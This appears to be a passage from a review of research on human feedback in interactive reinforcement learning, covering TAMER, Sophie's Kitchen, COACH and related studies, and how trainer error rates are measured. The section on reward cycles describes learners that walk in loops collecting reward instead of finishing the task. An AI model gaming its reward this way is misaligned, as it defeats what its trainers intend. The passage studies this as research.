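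### A robot that couldn't see what its trainer saw

On a physical robot, a trainer can press the right button at the right time and still produce a wrong label. Knox, Stone and Breazeal found this in 2013 when they used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot, to respond to an object that the trainer moved around (*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*). Infrared cameras tracked the robot and the object. The learner's state was the distance and direction of the object, and its actions were to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1.

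Knox was the only trainer, and he taught the robot five behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | Active training time |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 minutes |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 minutes |
| Look away | Turn until it faced away from the object | 5.9 minutes |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object was close in front, and otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 minutes |
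| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind it, as if repelled, and otherwise stay still | 7.3 minutes |

Each behaviour had one successful session. Knox and colleagues mention earlier sessions that failed, but not how many, so the success rate is unknown. They attribute nearly all the failures to differences between what the robot was doing or sensing and what the trainer believed it was doing or sensing.

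The most common cause was the object leaving the cameras' range. Its recorded position then stopped changing, and the trainer didn't realise. Suppose the last recorded position was straight ahead, but the trainer has since carried the object to the robot's left. The robot moves forward, and the trainer presses "bad" because it should have turned. The learner then records that moving forward is bad when the object is straight ahead, which is the opposite of what the trainer wants.

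This press would be wrong under a reference policy if the state came from the robot's log, which placed the object straight ahead, but right if the state came from a video of the room. An error rate calculated from a robot's logs can therefore count the robot's sensing errors as wrong feedback.

Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. They then taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions, each much shorter than the one for "go to". The shorter sessions can't be attributed to the alarm alone, because by then Knox had also found a better training strategy and had half a day more practice.

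The other mismatch was in timing. When Nexi switched actions, it took a moment to change speed, so the trainer still saw the old action after the new one had begun. If this lag were half a second and every 1.5-second action differed from the one before, a naive learner would credit 67% of presses to the wrong action, compared with 33% without the lag. Knox and colleagues set TAMER's delay distribution to a uniform 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which covers the trainer's reaction time but not this lag. They made actions long enough for the trainer to see and judge, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the others. They also made the robot repeat its last action when several actions had equal predictions, so that it would switch less often early in training.

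They also made some allowance for ordinary mistakes. The robot predicted an action's score by averaging labels from the most similar situations in which it had taken that action. The number of labels averaged was the square root of the number collected, rounded down. One wrong label would be a tenth of the average with 100 labels collected but half with only four, so a trainer's early mistakes could still have a large effect.

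Letting trainers see only what the robot senses might prevent some of these mismatches. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Crick and colleagues in which people controlled a robot while seeing either full video or a limited display that matched its sensors. People with the limited display did worse at the task, but the robot learned more from their examples. The participants were demonstrating the task rather than judging the robot's actions, so the benefit may not carry over to evaluative feedback.

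### Learners that misbehave to get more feedback

TAMER learns little from a trainer who rarely responds, because it ignores silence. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) studied what makes people give more feedback. Students trained agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for good and another for bad, and could press repeatedly for stronger feedback.

In the first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching a learner, while 30 believed they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their learners performed about equally well. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. These results did not support Knox and colleagues' idea that the teachers might stop responding once the learner was good enough.

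This is mildly reassuring for studies in which people judge recordings, such as Yu and colleagues'. But it tests only the effect of what people believed, because the supposed recording was a live learner that responded to the students' feedback. A real recording would not improve in response to feedback.

The second experiment used a learner that played worse when its trainer stopped responding. It kept a running measure of how often she had responded, heavily weighted towards the last few pieces. If she had responded to every piece and then missed one, the measure would fall from 1 to 0.2. The lower the measure, the more likely the learner was to choose a placement it predicted she would dislike.

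Knox and colleagues compared 30 students who trained this learner with 19 whose learner always made its best move. In a third group, 30 people trained learners that played badly on a schedule copied from someone else's session, so the trainers' own silence had no effect on when the bad play occurred. The researchers wanted to see whether people respond to bad play in general or to bad play that follows their own silence.

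The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The learners that always made their best move performed significantly better than those in either other group (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024), even though the researchers turned the misbehaviour off for the tests.

Feedback differed only when Knox and colleagues excluded trainers whose learners cleared few lines, along with anyone paired with them. The remaining trainers responded somewhat more often to the learner that reacted to their silence than to the one that always made its best move, but the difference was marginal (p < 0.1). The researchers excluded poor performers because a learner that hasn't learned to play can't visibly misbehave. But misbehaviour also made learners perform worse, so the exclusion removed more people from some groups than from others. It left ten people to compare with 16, and they were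 no longer random samples of their original groups. Knox and colleagues describe the result as evidence that misbehaviour increases attention, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Knox and colleagues suggest that performance may have dropped because frustrated trainers labelled moves less accurately, or because accurate labels on bad moves were less useful for choosing among good ones. They propose relabelling all the moves with one fixed rule to see whether the difference remains. Comparing the trainers' labels with such a rule would also have given an error rate, but they report neither test.

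The wording of the instructions also seemed to affect how often people gave feedback. In the first experiment, students were told to press a key if the learner had made a good or bad move. In the second, they were told to press one if they felt it was "necessary" to reward or punish the learner. Students with the ordinary learner gave less feedback under the second wording, as the researchers had intended. How often people stay silent in a study may therefore depend partly on its instructions.

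In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues looked for ways to get more and better feedback. Their learners displayed either a measure of confidence in each action or a summary of past performance. According to the robot study by Knox and colleagues, these displays affected how much feedback people gave and how well the learners performed.

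### When the machine misreads the trainer

Some systems read a trainer's face or brain activity instead of waiting for a button press. They can misread these signals, which adds decoding error. If a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and the decoder misreads 15% of her signals at random, 18.5% of the labels will be wrong. The total is slightly less than 20% because the two errors sometimes cancel out. Most of the wrong labels would come from the decoder, so reporting 18.5% as the trainer's error rate would be misleading.

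Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues studied trainers' faces in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), partly because people training TAMER learners tend to press keys often at first and rarely later. They recorded 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, while each trained a character in a Mario game. The character learned only from the key presses. Afterwards, they trained a neural network on recordings of 498 people to predict from a trainer's face whether the trainer had pressed the positive or negative key.

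The predictions were more accurate for people who had been told that the learner would use their expressions, because these people tended to exaggerate them. Competition with other trainers improved accuracy further. In a simulation, a learner could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

These accuracies measure how well the network predicted which key a person pressed, and that key may have been the wrong one. Suppose 8.5% of presses were slips, the error rate Loftin and colleagues measured among their volunteers, and people's faces always showed what they thought. A network that interpreted every face correctly would then score only 91.5%. But if someone laughed when Mario fell into a pit and correctly pressed the negative key, a network that classified the laugh as approval would turn her correct judgement into a wrong label.

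In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) used error-related potentials, patterns of brain activity that occur when a person notices an unusual or mistaken action. Participants gestured to show a robot arm which way to move, and the robot had to learn what each gesture meant. After each movement, the robot received a reward of 1 if a decoder found no error signal and −0.25 if it found one.

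Random decoding errors slow this kind of learning but don't necessarily prevent it. For example, if the decoder misclassified 20% of responses to both correct and incorrect movements, the reward would average 0.75 for a correct movement and 0 for an incorrect one, so the robot could still tell them apart. In the experiment, the robot learned with every participant when it started with some prior knowledge, and with all but one when it started with none.

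The camera that recorded the gestures was another source of error. Suppose a participant gestures left, but the camera records "right", and the robot correctly follows the recorded gesture. The participant sees it move the wrong way, and the decoder detects the error signal. The robot is then penalised for responding correctly to "right", even though neither the participant nor the decoder has made a mistake. If the decoder had missed the signal, the two machine errors would have cancelled out, and the robot would have learned the correct response to "right".

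When the decoder detects an error signal in such cases, Kim and colleagues classify the detection as correct given what the participant saw, but as a false alarm given what the robot recorded. As with Nexi, whether the feedback counts as wrong depends on which point of view the researchers use.

A participant who misses the robot's movement can also cause a wrong label, even if the camera and decoder work perfectly. Kim and colleagues left this kind of error out of their analysis because the task was simple and participants said they rarely missed a movement.

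## Sophie's Kitchen: rewards meant as guidance or encouragement

A learner can misread a reward even when the trainer's timing is perfect and the robot's sensors work, because the trainer may not have meant "that last action was right". Thomaz and colleagues used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen to study what people mean by their rewards. Most of their trainers rewarded objects that the robot hadn't used yet, apparently to suggest what it should do next. They also gave far more positive than negative rewards, even while the robot was behaving badly.

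The researchers didn't mark individual rewards as right or wrong, so the study gives no error rate. It does help explain how other researchers can count a trainer's sensible message as an error.

### Eighteen people teach a robot to bake

Sophie, a simulated robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake a cake, it has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick something up, put it down, or use one object on another. The game has about 10,000 states. If Sophie makes certain mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, it loses a point and everything goes back to the start.

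Trainers gave a reward between −1 and 1 by holding down the mouse button and dragging up for positive or down for negative. They could click on an object while doing this to show that the reward was about that object, which the instructions compared to saying, "Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". The learning algorithm ignored which object they clicked on, and the researchers recorded it only to learn what people were trying to communicate. The robot didn't wait for a reward before carrying on.

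Eighteen people trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it could bake alone afterward, and all but one taught it the task. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they knew more about it than most people would. A software error interrupted four of the sessions, and some analyses cover only the 13 people who finished.

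### Rewards for what the robot should do next

The instructions described all rewards as feedback, so a reward for an object should have been about the last object Sophie used. For 8 of the 18 people, fewer than half of the object rewards were about that object. Many said in interviews that they had been showing Sophie which object to use next, or which to avoid. Such rewards are anticipatory, because they refer to actions that haven't happened yet.

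Other participants said they hadn't understood what object rewards meant, so a mismatch isn't always a hint. Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked at what people did when Sophie faced an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. The recipe starts from that situation, so a positive reward for the bowl can hardly be praise for progress. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf.

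One weakness of this test is that every attempt starts with the empty bowl and tray on the shelf, so someone who clicked on objects out of curiosity would often have clicked on them there. The interviews make it much more likely that people were hinting. But the interface may have encouraged this, because clicking on a bowl is an easy way to point at it. People with only a "good" and a "bad" button might hint less, although researchers would also find it harder to notice when they did.

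### What the robot learns from a hint

Sophie learned through Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of each action's Q-value. After every action, it updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Suppose all the estimates are 0 and every object is on the shelf. Sophie picks up the flour and puts it back, which achieves nothing. To get Sophie to take the bowl next, the trainer clicks on the empty bowl and sends +1.

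The algorithm credits the trainer's reward to putting the flour down, which raises that action's value to 0.3. The value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. Sophie now has seven options (pick up any of the five objects, or turn left or right), all with a value of 0, so the chance that it picks up the bowl is still one in seven, as it was before the hint.

If Sophie happens to pick up the flour again, the value of doing so rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, because it leads to an action worth 0.3. Sophie then puts the flour back, since that is the best action it knows. The trainer repeats her hint, and the value of putting the flour back rises to 0.53. Now picking up the flour is the only option at the shelf with a value above 0. The trainer has asked for the bowl twice, and Sophie has learned to keep picking up the flour and putting it back. (This example leaves out the game's own rewards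 and the small margin within which the algorithm treats values as tied.)

A researcher who compared these rewards with a reference policy would count both as wrong because they seem to be praise for a wasted move, although both are right for the move the trainer had in mind. Suppose one in five of a trainer's rewards is a positive hint and the rest are accurate judgements of past actions. If half of the robot's actions are wrong, the trainer's measured error rate will be 10%. Early in training, when 80% of the actions might be wrong, it will be 16%.

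TAMER's method of dividing a reward among recent actions wouldn't fix this, because it credits only actions already taken. A wider window would just spread the hint over more of the wrong actions.

### More praise than the robot had earned

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that the rewards were mostly positive because Sophie improved.

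A majority of positive rewards doesn't mean that any of them are wrong. The reward-focused trainers of the virtual dog also gave mostly positive labels, because they stayed silent after mistakes. But Sophie's trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, so they were probably silent less often. Combining that figure with the average share of rewards that were positive gives roughly 54 positive rewards for every 100 actions. If only 30 of those actions were correct, and nobody rewarded the same action twice, at least 24 positive rewards followed wrong actions. Thomaz and colleagues don't report how many actions were correct, so the real number could be higher or lower.

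They suggest two explanations. People may have used positive rewards as encouragement, and several participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may have given up on negative rewards because these seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning robot changes its estimates after a punishment but doesn't visibly react, so the trainer may think it has ignored the punishment.

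Hints probably contributed too, since someone who wants Sophie to take the bowl will usually send a positive reward. A simpler possibility is that people were lenient and approved of any action that did no harm. Leniency and encouragement look the same in a log of rewards, although leniency is still a judgement of the last action and encouragement needn't refer to any particular action.

### Trainers who change their approach

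The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. For many people, it approached or passed 1. In interviews, people said they gave more rewards once they realised that their feedback was helping. Many had also noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in sudden stages. This describes Q-learning fairly well, because what the robot has learned often becomes visible only when it starts again after a failure.

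Rewards for particular objects became less common as many people tried them early on and then stopped. Many told the interviewers that these rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, because an object reward had the same effect as any other reward. The interviews suggest that people meant these rewards as a deliberate signal and stopped when Sophie didn't respond, though boredom with an extra feature could produce the same decline.

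But the trainers may not have stopped hinting. A trainer who stops clicking on the bowl can still send a general positive reward just before she hopes Sophie will pick it up, and the log would not show that this reward was a hint.

### Separate channels for guidance and encouragement

If people use rewards to send several kinds of message, a separate way to send each kind should help. Thomaz and colleagues redesigned the game so that trainers gave ordinary feedback with the left mouse button and guidance with the right. When a trainer right-clicked on an object just before Sophie chose its next action, the algorithm tried to choose an action that used that object.

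In a second user study, Thomaz and colleagues found significant improvements on several measures of learning. One was that Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task with guidance, according to MacQuarrie (2012), who summarises the five experiments in Thomaz and Breazeal's later paper *Teachable Robots* (2008).

This shows that people had useful guidance to give, but not that misread hints had been slowing Sophie down by 39%, because guidance also narrows the robot's choices. At the start of the game, one click on the bowl reduces Sophie's options from seven to one, which should speed up learning even if nobody had tried to hint through rewards. A drop in rewards for empty bowls on the shelf would be better evidence that people had moved their hints to the new button.

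In the next experiment, Sophie looked at objects before acting, and looked longer when it was less certain what to do. According to MacQuarrie, trainers gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was certain. They may well have been responding to its uncertainty, but the longer looks also gave them more time to click.

To test the idea of encouragement, the researchers let trainers aim a reward at Sophie itself instead of at the kitchen. They had planned this as an outlet for general remarks such as "Doing good Sophie!". MacQuarrie reports that the amounts of positive and negative reward evened out with this option, as we would expect if encouragement had been inflating the positive rewards. But she gives no percentages, and some leniency may have remained, because an even split could still be generous to a robot that makes mostly mistakes.

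The last experiment addressed punishments that seemed to have no effect. After a negative reward, Sophie reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. Participants felt less ignored, and the robot learned faster. Part of the speedup could come from the reversal itself, which takes the robot back to where it was before the mistake.

Reversing the action also makes sense if negative feedback is about what should happen next as well as the past action. Thomaz and colleagues report experiments with a robot and a computer game that suggest this in *Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback*. When a trainer presses "bad" because Sophie has picked up the eggs too early, the trainer may also be asking Sophie to put them down. Ordinary Q-learning lowers the value of picking up the eggs but doesn't prompt Sophie to put them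 down.

### Judging an action before it happens

Sophie's guidance button lets a trainer suggest an object, but not judge what the robot is about to do. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, added feedback on planned actions to TAMER on the robot Nexi. While Nexi carried out one action, it announced the next one aloud. The trainer had four buttons, two for judging what Nexi had done and two for judging what it planned to do.

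Suppose Nexi is turning left and announces "forward" as its next action, which would take it towards a wall. With ordinary TAMER, if the trainer presses "bad" to stop it, the learner applies most of that feedback to the left turn. With the extra buttons, the learner applies her "bad" to moving forward from the state it predicts after the turn. It treats this label like one for a completed action, so it can learn that moving forward there is bad without hitting the wall.

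Knox and colleagues point out that a robot can lose a lot of time recovering from a bad move. They had also noticed in informal tests that trainers give feedback on actions that haven't happened yet. But the system was a prototype, and they had not yet compared training with four buttons to training with two. The extra buttons could lead to more slips, and if Nexi mispredicts where it will be after the turn, a correct judgement will be stored under the wrong state.

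They hoped to replace the separate buttons with speech and use the trainer's pitch and volume to tell whether she was referring to a past or a planned action. Speech would be more natural, but the robot could again confuse the two.

### Correct labels that teach a dog to walk in circles

Rewards can also mislead a learner even when each one is a correct judgement of the last action, depending on how the learner uses them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compared two ways a trainer might use rewards. She might use them as incentives, arranged so that a learner that maximises its total reward ends up doing what she wants. Or she might use them as signals to tell the learner whether each action was right.

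They had to teach a virtual dog to cross a garden on a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to follow a path up two squares and right two squares to a house at the top right. The other four squares are flower beds, which the dog should avoid.

Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for every correct step and −0.5 for every wrong one, and the dog makes this circuit:

| Step | Move | Feedback | Running total |
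|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Right along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Down through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Left, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it began and has gained a point. Going straight to the house would earn 2 points, but walking the circuit first would earn 3, so a learner that maximises reward will keep circling as long as it has time. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. The trainer has labelled all six moves correctly, so her error rate is zero.

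In the first experiment, 39 online workers judged all 24 possible moves on the grid, each made by a different dog. They used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between. Afterwards, they said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures, such as two scoldings and three praises, to no feedback. The researchers used these answers to identify loops that gave the dog a net reward, without deciding for themselves how many praises make up for a scolding. Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one such loop.

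The researchers put "knowingly" in quotation marks when they say these people produced the loops. That caution is sensible, because the workers saw the moves one at a time in a random order and could easily have failed to notice that some of them formed a loop. The result didn't depend much on the type of feedback. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created a loop when they could choose between shocks, taps, rubs and treats, and 35 of 40 did when they could only scold or praise.

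The workers' responses also fell into two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 seemed to judge where the dog ended up, so they rewarded any step onto the path, even one that took the dog away from the house. A researcher who used the shortest route as the reference policy would count a reward for a step away from the house as a mistake. Three of the 22 moves that don't start from the house go backwards along the path, so a trainer who always followed this rule would have a measured error rate of at least 14%. But she might be teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

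### Trainers who keep rewarding the loop

Ho and colleagues then had people train a single dog over several simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of feedback, and on one of the last days it walked the six-step circuit. After two perfect days, people's feedback for the circuit still added up to +0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the total was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People rewarded correct steps less as the dog improved, but kept rewarding them.

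In each of the last three experiments, 180 people trained learners that actually responded to their feedback. The learners appeared as dogs in two experiments and as a four-year-old boy in the third. Some learners treated each reward as evidence about which policy the trainer wanted, as Loftin and colleagues' algorithms do, while the others tried to maximise their total reward.

People successfully taught the learners that treated rewards as signals. The reward-maximising learners generally stayed on the path, but they often walked back and forth collecting rewards instead of finishing the task. The trainers didn't cut the rewards for steps along the path in response. In the first of these experiments, they gave slightly more of these rewards to the learners that were best at planning how to collect reward.

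A simulated trainer taught the task to all of the reward-maximising learners by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. The problem was therefore the way people gave rewards. Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using rewards as signals.

### Deliberate signals or habit?

The loops are strong evidence that people don't plan their rewards as a system of incentives, but weaker evidence that each reward is a deliberate message, because someone who praises every good step out of habit will create the same loops. If she keeps praising each step while the dog walks back and forth for days, habit seems at least as likely an explanation as careful communication. She may also see that something is wrong but not know how to fix it.

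Research on punishment between people offers some support for the idea that people use feedback to send a message. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports separate experiments in which people expected a punishment that sent a clear message but caused the offender no loss to work as well as one that did cause a loss. This shows how people expect punishment to work, but not what they mean when they press a button to give an agent feedback.

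Anticipatory rewards are harder to explain as a habit. People told interviewers that they were pointing to the next object, and many stopped using object rewards when these had no special effect. A lenient trainer might approve of a pointless move but would have no particular reason to reward an empty bowl that the robot hadn't touched.

Encouragement is harder to separate from leniency. Ho and colleagues' first experiment counts against the idea that people are lenient with every learner, because the average feedback was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. But those workers had to judge every possible move, including many bad ones, and never saw the same dog twice. Sophie's trainers worked with one robot throughout and could choose when to respond, so they had more reason to encourage it and more freedom to ignore its mistakes.

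One way to distinguish leniency from encouragement would be to show people the same wrong moves and tell only half of them that the learner will receive their feedback. If both groups approved of the moves equally often, leniency would be the better explanation. If approval was more common among those told the learner would receive it, they were probably trying to encourage the learner. Knox, Glass and colleagues made a similar comparison in their Tetris study, but they measured how often the two groups gave feedback, not whether they approved of the same moves.

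## Scores that depend on progress and partial credit

A trainer may reward a mediocre move because the learner usually does something worse. She may also give a failed attempt a few points for the parts it got right. Her feedback can look wrong or erratic when researchers compare it with a fixed answer key, even though she is following a rule.

### The same step, praised and punished

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge an action partly by how well the learner has been doing. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a long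 detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. Zero meant "do nothing". The dog walked to the goal three times, and the researchers had programmed all three walks in advance. The third walk was always the detour, but the first two depended on the worker's group. The table shows how each group scored the first step of the third walk.

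| Group | First two walks | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving group's scores differed significantly from those of both other groups (p < 0.01), which didn't differ significantly from each other. Earlier researchers had noticed that people give less feedback as a learner improves, but those trainers may have been tired. Tiredness can't easily explain these results, because all three groups had watched the same number of walks.

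MacGlashan and colleagues don't give the number of workers. Judging from their means, standard deviations and test statistics, each group probably had very roughly 15 to 20. The improving group's mean is well below its median, so some of its members must have punished the step quite harshly. Each worker saw only one history, so the study shows that a dog's past changes the average score, but not how many individual trainers would change theirs.

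### How much better than usual?

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value of the learner's choices, weighted by how often the learner makes each one. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0 points, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The next table shows how each route's advantage changes as the dog's habits improve, with each route counted as a single choice.

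| The dog's habit | Average value | Advantage of green squares | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% green squares, 10% detour | 0.6 | −0.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
| 50% green squares, 50% detour | 3 | −3 | +3 | +7 |
| Always the detour | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Always the shortest safe route | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The detour is worth 6 points throughout. It gets praise while the dog usually tramples the green squares, no feedback once the detour is a habit, and criticism once the dog knows the shortest route.

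Professional animal trainers work in much the same way, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. They gradually stop rewarding a good action as the animal adopts it, and give bigger rewards for bigger improvements. They may also reward an imperfect action at first and punish it later. MacGlashan and colleagues call this "policy shaping", though it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name.

The workers' scores match the advantage only roughly. The steady group averaged −18.3, whereas an exact match would have given it an average of zero and made the degrading group the harshest. The steady group had been told to get the dog to the goal as fast as possible, so its members may have compared the detour partly with the shortest route. They were also watching the dog make the same mistake for the third time. But if everyone had judged the step only against the shortest route, the improving group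 should have punished it as much as the others did. People seem to judge by both a fixed standard and a sense of progress.

### How COACH uses feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers who give this kind of feedback. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates whether each result was better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) explains, her feedback simply takes the place of the advantage in the learning rule:

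change in policy = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

Suppose the dog is equally likely to choose the green squares or the detour. It takes the detour, and the trainer gives +1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the standard "softmax" formula for turning preferences into probabilities, the chance of the detour rises from 50% to 62%. A second +1 raises it to 71%. If the trainer then says nothing, the chance stays at 71%, because silence doesn't change a COACH learner's preferences.

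If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, COACH will eventually settle on a policy that no small change can improve. This guarantee still holds if the trainer shifts all her scores for a given state up or down by the same amount. In principle, then, COACH could still learn from the steady group despite its negative average, as long as people scored better actions higher.

COACH can also credit feedback to earlier actions, with less weight the further back they are. This could cause the credit assignment errors that affect TAMER, but *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that one version of COACH still converges when feedback equals the advantage. The advantages of a learner's usual choices average to zero. In the second row of the table, for example, the dog gets −3 half the time and +3 the other half. Feedback on later actions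 that is also credited to an earlier one therefore cancels out in the long run.

### When a reward makes the robot stop doing the right thing

TAMER can respond badly to a trainer who praises less as the learner improves, because it learns to predict her exact score. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

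Suppose the robot predicts a score of 4 for staying still and 3.5 for moving forward. If the trainer gives it a reward of 1 for staying still, the reward is 3 points below the prediction. Correcting 30% of that error lowers the prediction for staying still to 3.1, so moving forward now has the higher score. The trainer pressed the right button at the right time, but the robot learned the opposite of what she meant. With COACH, by contrast, any positive reward makes the action more likely.

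The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built for, so this isn't a fair test of how the two algorithms would compare if ordinary people did the training.

The researchers also compared the two algorithms on a simulated grid. When the simulated trainer gave exact advantages, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 attempts. When the trainer gave fixed rewards for correct actions, both algorithms did well and TAMER was slightly better. The better algorithm for a real trainer therefore depends on how she gives feedback. The workers' scores fell between these two kinds of feedback.

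### Why an answer key finds contradictions

Suppose a trainer sees the dog take the detour 20 times. She rewards the first ten detours, when the dog usually runs through the green squares, and punishes the last ten, when it usually takes the shortest route.

Her ten rewards are wrong if the reference policy allows only the shortest route, and her ten punishments are wrong if it allows any safe route. In both cases her error rate for the detour is 50%, the same as if she had pressed the buttons at random. But if researchers judged each label by the detour's advantage at the time, she would have made no mistakes.

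To calculate that error rate, researchers would need to save the learner's policy every time the trainer gives feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this effect "model dependency" and recommends measuring feedback during training to find it. But a trainer can't see the policy and has to guess it from the actions she has watched. If the dog has just learned the shortest route but she hasn't seen it take that route, she may still praise the detour. She would be wrong about the dog's current habit but right that the detour is better than what she has seen it do.

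Good teaching can even require rewards for moving in the wrong direction. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had people teach a virtual dog to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. The dog started on the tile next to its door and returned there each time it got home, so it would rarely visit the far tiles without encouragement. The researchers calculated that the best plan, which took 11 steps on average, was to get the dog to walk away from home first, then teach it to come back from each tile. An answer key based on the finished policy would mark every reward for walking away as an error. An ideal trainer would follow this plan, but people may not think that far ahead.

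### Partial credit in a card game

Even when a learner isn't improving, two trainers can disagree about which of its failures is better. Georgiou and colleagues studied this with a Stretch, a one-armed mobile robot that pointed at cards in the game Set. Each card has a number, shape, colour and fill, each of which comes in three versions. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. The robot had to find the only set among 12 cards.

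The 36 participants first tried each board themselves for up to a minute, then saw the solution and watched the robot try. They scored every attempt from 1 to 10, knowing that the robot wouldn't learn from their scores during the session. Everyone saw the same eight boards and 34 attempts, 26 of which failed.

Successful attempts earned an average of 9.87 points, so people almost completely agreed about them. Failures averaged 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36. Georgiou and colleagues expected people to give partial credit for two things:

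- the number of chosen cards that belonged to the solution, from 0 to 3
- the number of features on which the chosen cards satisfied the rules, from 0 to 4

Two ways of giving partial credit can rank the same attempts differently. Suppose the robot's first attempt includes two cards from the solution, but its three cards satisfy the rules on only one feature. Its second attempt includes no cards from the solution but satisfies the rules on three features. A trainer who rewards getting close to this board's solution might give 1 point plus 3 for each correct card, scoring the attempts 7 and 1. A trainer who rewards getting close to following the rules might give 1 point plus 2.25 for each satisfied feature, scoring them 3.25 and 7.75. Both trainers would give a correct set 10.

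To find out which rule each person used, the researchers fitted a linear regression to each participant's scores, which finds the weights for cards and features that best predict those scores. Nine people gave significant weight only to cards, seven only to features, and 20 to both. Their explanations in interviews were consistent with these differences. With only 34 scores per person, though, some people who seemed to use only one factor may have given the other a small weight that the test missed.

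On average, the regressions explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores (R² = 0.84), ranging from 61% to 98%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the variation is the gap between successes and failures. That gap accounts for about 57% of the variation in everyone's scores combined, based on the published averages. The regressions still show that people's scores for failures were far from random, but an R² calculated from the failures alone would better measure how well the regressions explain partial credit.

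People didn't seem to score the robot more generously when a board was hard. They failed to solve 60% of the boards themselves, but neither their difficulty ratings nor the time they took predicted the scores they gave. They could count the robot's correct cards only because the researchers had shown them the answer. Trainers who don't know the answer might rely more on the rules.

### Consistent trainers, very different results

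Georgiou and colleagues then tested whether these scoring rules were equally good for training a robot. They turned each person's regression into a simulated trainer that applied the same weights every time. Each trainer scored attempts on 10 million boards, and a neural network learned to predict the scores. The network then looked for the set on new boards by choosing the three cards with the highest predicted score. They used eight-card boards to keep this manageable.

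The networks found the set on 62.9% of new boards on average, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. An eight-card board has 56 possible selections, so random guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. The worst network had therefore learned almost nothing, even though its 10 million scores contained no slips or changes of mind.

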